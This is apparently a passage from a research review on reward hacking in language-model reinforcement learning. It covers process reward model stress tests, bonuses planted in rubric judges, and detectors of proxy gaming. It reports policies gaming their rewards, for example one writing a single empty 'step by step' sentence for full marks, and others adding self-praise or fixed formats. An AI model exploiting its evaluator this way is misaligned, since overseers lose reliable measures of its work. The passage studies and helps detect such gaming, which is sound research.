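In the example where agreeing responses score one point higher, the correction is one point. It has not been tested in training, and it requires a reliable detector of agreement. A policy could also learn to exploit the detector's errors, for instance by leaving out objections to the user's view rather than openly agreeing with it.

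### Robust to rewording, but easy to exploit

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) stress-tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and trained policies against them with reinforcement learning. They compared two families. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM looks for the first mistake, so its score for a solution is the lowest step score. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, so its score for a solution is the last step's score. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

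They made eight kinds of change to maths solutions and recorded the average change in score.

| Change | Qwen, 7B | Skywork, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Should not matter:* rephrase | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Lengthen | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorten | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| *Should lower the score:* change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
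| Replace the question with another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models pass the invariance probes easily. Skywork fails most of the sensitivity probes, while Qwen does well on two and badly on the others. The result for replaced questions is unclear, because according to the paper's discussion Skywork reliably penalizes them and Qwen mostly misses them, but the averages indicate the opposite. The test with false assumptions may be too strict. In the printed example, the solution gains a sentence that assumes two numbers are greater than 20, but the calculation doesn't visibly change, so a small penalty might be fair.

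In a separate stage, Tiwari and colleagues searched for added text that raises the score of flawed solutions. The three models they tested differed widely in how well they resisted this text.

In the final stage, they trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to a prompt relative to one another. Against the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, the policy's average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded 3% to 4%. Against the Qwen model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps, with no correct answers. The policy had learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, which gets full marks from a model that checks for mistakes because it contains none.

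Qwen did better than Skywork on the stress test because it was at least as steady under most harmless changes and reacted more strongly to most errors. But it failed faster and more completely in training. The probe that removed the question may have been a warning, because a score that hardly depends on the question can't depend much on whether the response answers it. However, none of the eight changes tested an empty solution.

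The policy trained against Skywork wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong. To find out how much of its score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to problems from the following year's competition. The starting policy averaged 0.246 on these problems and the trained policy 0.641, but the rephrased solutions averaged 0.472. Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, since few of the policy's answers were right in training.

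This loss is about eight times the 0.02 loss that rephrasing caused for the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model in the audit. Some of the difference could come from model size, since the training run used the smaller version. Tiwari and colleagues also don't report how rephrasing affects the starting policy's solutions. Still, the comparison suggests that a score can be steady under rephrasing on an audit set but depend heavily on wording in the responses that training produces.

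The near-zero accuracy is limited evidence of damage, because a policy this small may have been unable to solve such problems under any reward, and the experiment has no run that rewards correct answers directly. The experiment does show that both scores could rise almost to the maximum without real progress.

### Planting a bias of known size

Testers usually can't tell how large a reward model's weakness is or when a policy begins to exploit it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem by adding the weakness themselves. One language model scores each response against a rubric, and a second checks whether the response has a chosen irrelevant feature:

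score = rubric score + 0.5 · (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. On each dataset, they tested four features that earned a bonus: particular words, blessing phrases, praise for the response itself, and a fixed three-part format. The rubric score served as the gold reward. They dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the bonus had visibly raised the average score and the feature had become common among the top-scoring responses.

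The last column below shows how much worse each policy did on a benchmark for the same kind of task than one trained without the bonus.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Early odds ratio | Exploitation starts at step | Loss, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 6.0 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 6.0 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 9.6 |
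| VerInstruct | Blessing phrases | – | Never | – |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 4.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 3.0 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 11.3 |
| HealthBench | Three-part format | – | Never | – |

The bonus was the same in all eight settings, so a perfect stress test that added the feature to a response would have measured an unearned gain of 0.5 every time (ignoring any reaction from the rubric judge). Yet the consequences ranged from no exploitation to a loss of 11.3 points. Even a tester who knows the exact size of a weakness cannot predict the damage from size alone.

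Wang and colleagues explain when exploitation starts with an odds ratio from the first 60 training steps: the odds that a successful response has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If 20% of successful responses and 10% of unsuccessful ones had the feature, the ratio would be (0.2 / 0.8) / (0.1 / 0.9) = 2.25. When the ratio is high, training that rewards good responses also makes the feature more common, so the policy finds the bonus sooner. Across the six settings with exploitation, the Spearman correlation between the ratio and the step at which exploitation starts is −0.83. Six is a small sample, but the pattern held when the size of the bonus was changed to 0.3 or 1.0.

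The ratio doesn't predict how much damage exploitation does. On both datasets, the policy discovered self-praise last, and self-praise did the most damage. The ratio also doesn't explain why two settings showed no exploitation. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the features being too rare in the policy's responses for training to find them in time.

Once exploitation began, its speed depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded in at least 95% of attempts for words, blessings and self-praise, but only 66% for the three-part format. The format was also the only feature that spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, whatever the size of the bonus.

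A developer could sample the policy before training to estimate how common a feature is, how it relates to success, and how easily the policy can produce it. A score that describes only the reward model doesn't include this information. Planted bonuses are simpler than natural biases, which overlap and vary from prompt to prompt, so forecasts for real reward models would probably be less clear.

### Stress tests during training

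If the important information comes from the policy, another option is to keep testing while it trains. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, apply perturbations to the policy's latest responses to see whether a high score depends on format. For each response, they create five versions with a different format, such as bullet points instead of paragraphs, and five that paraphrase the text or extract its key information. They then compute

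format sensitivity = original score − average score of the reformatted versions

content sensitivity = original score − average score of the reworded versions

G = format sensitivity / (format sensitivity + content sensitivity + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A value of G above a chosen threshold indicates gaming, meaning the response raised its score through format rather than quality. In one of Akter and colleagues' examples, a clear summary has a format sensitivity of 0.08 and a content sensitivity of 0.15, so G is about 0.35.

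Akter and colleagues' definition of G has two problems. They state that G lies between 0 and 1, but the sensitivities in their example of gaming, 0.31 and −0.12, give 1.6. More importantly, a paraphrase shouldn't change the quality of a response, so a good judge would score both versions the same. Its content sensitivity would then be near zero, and even a tiny format sensitivity would push G close to 1. The measure could therefore raise false alarms about judges that are robust to rewording.

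The experiments covered four tasks, two sizes of Llama 3 as the policy, two training methods, and two judges (GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B), for 32 conditions in total. Three people labelled 1,200 pairs of responses. The full detector combines G with two other signals, one of which tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings.

The detector's headline precision (the share of alarms that were correct) is 74.2%, and its headline recall (the share of gamed responses it caught) is 78.6%. But these figures match those for GPT-4 judging summaries, the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. Averaged over all eight, precision is 72.0% and recall is 75.6%. People labelled 17.1% of responses as gamed, so among 1,000 responses the detector would raise about 180 alarms, of which roughly 130 would be correct, and miss about 40 gamed responses.

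The perturbation test improved the detector modestly. The full detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.734, compared with 0.694 without the test. A detector that used only length scored 0.534. Akter and colleagues also report 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for game-playing and simulated robot control. However, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reports the same precision and recall for six detectors that don't use a perturbation test, so these figures don't support the new method.

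Each run had ten checkpoints, and alarms came a median of three checkpoints before human raters noticed a decline in quality. In the runs that Akter and colleagues describe in most detail, the falling correlation with human ratings triggered the alarm, so the perturbations may not be responsible for the early warning. Acting on the alarms, for example by switching judges or penalizing format, raised the policies' win rate with human raters by 8.3 points.
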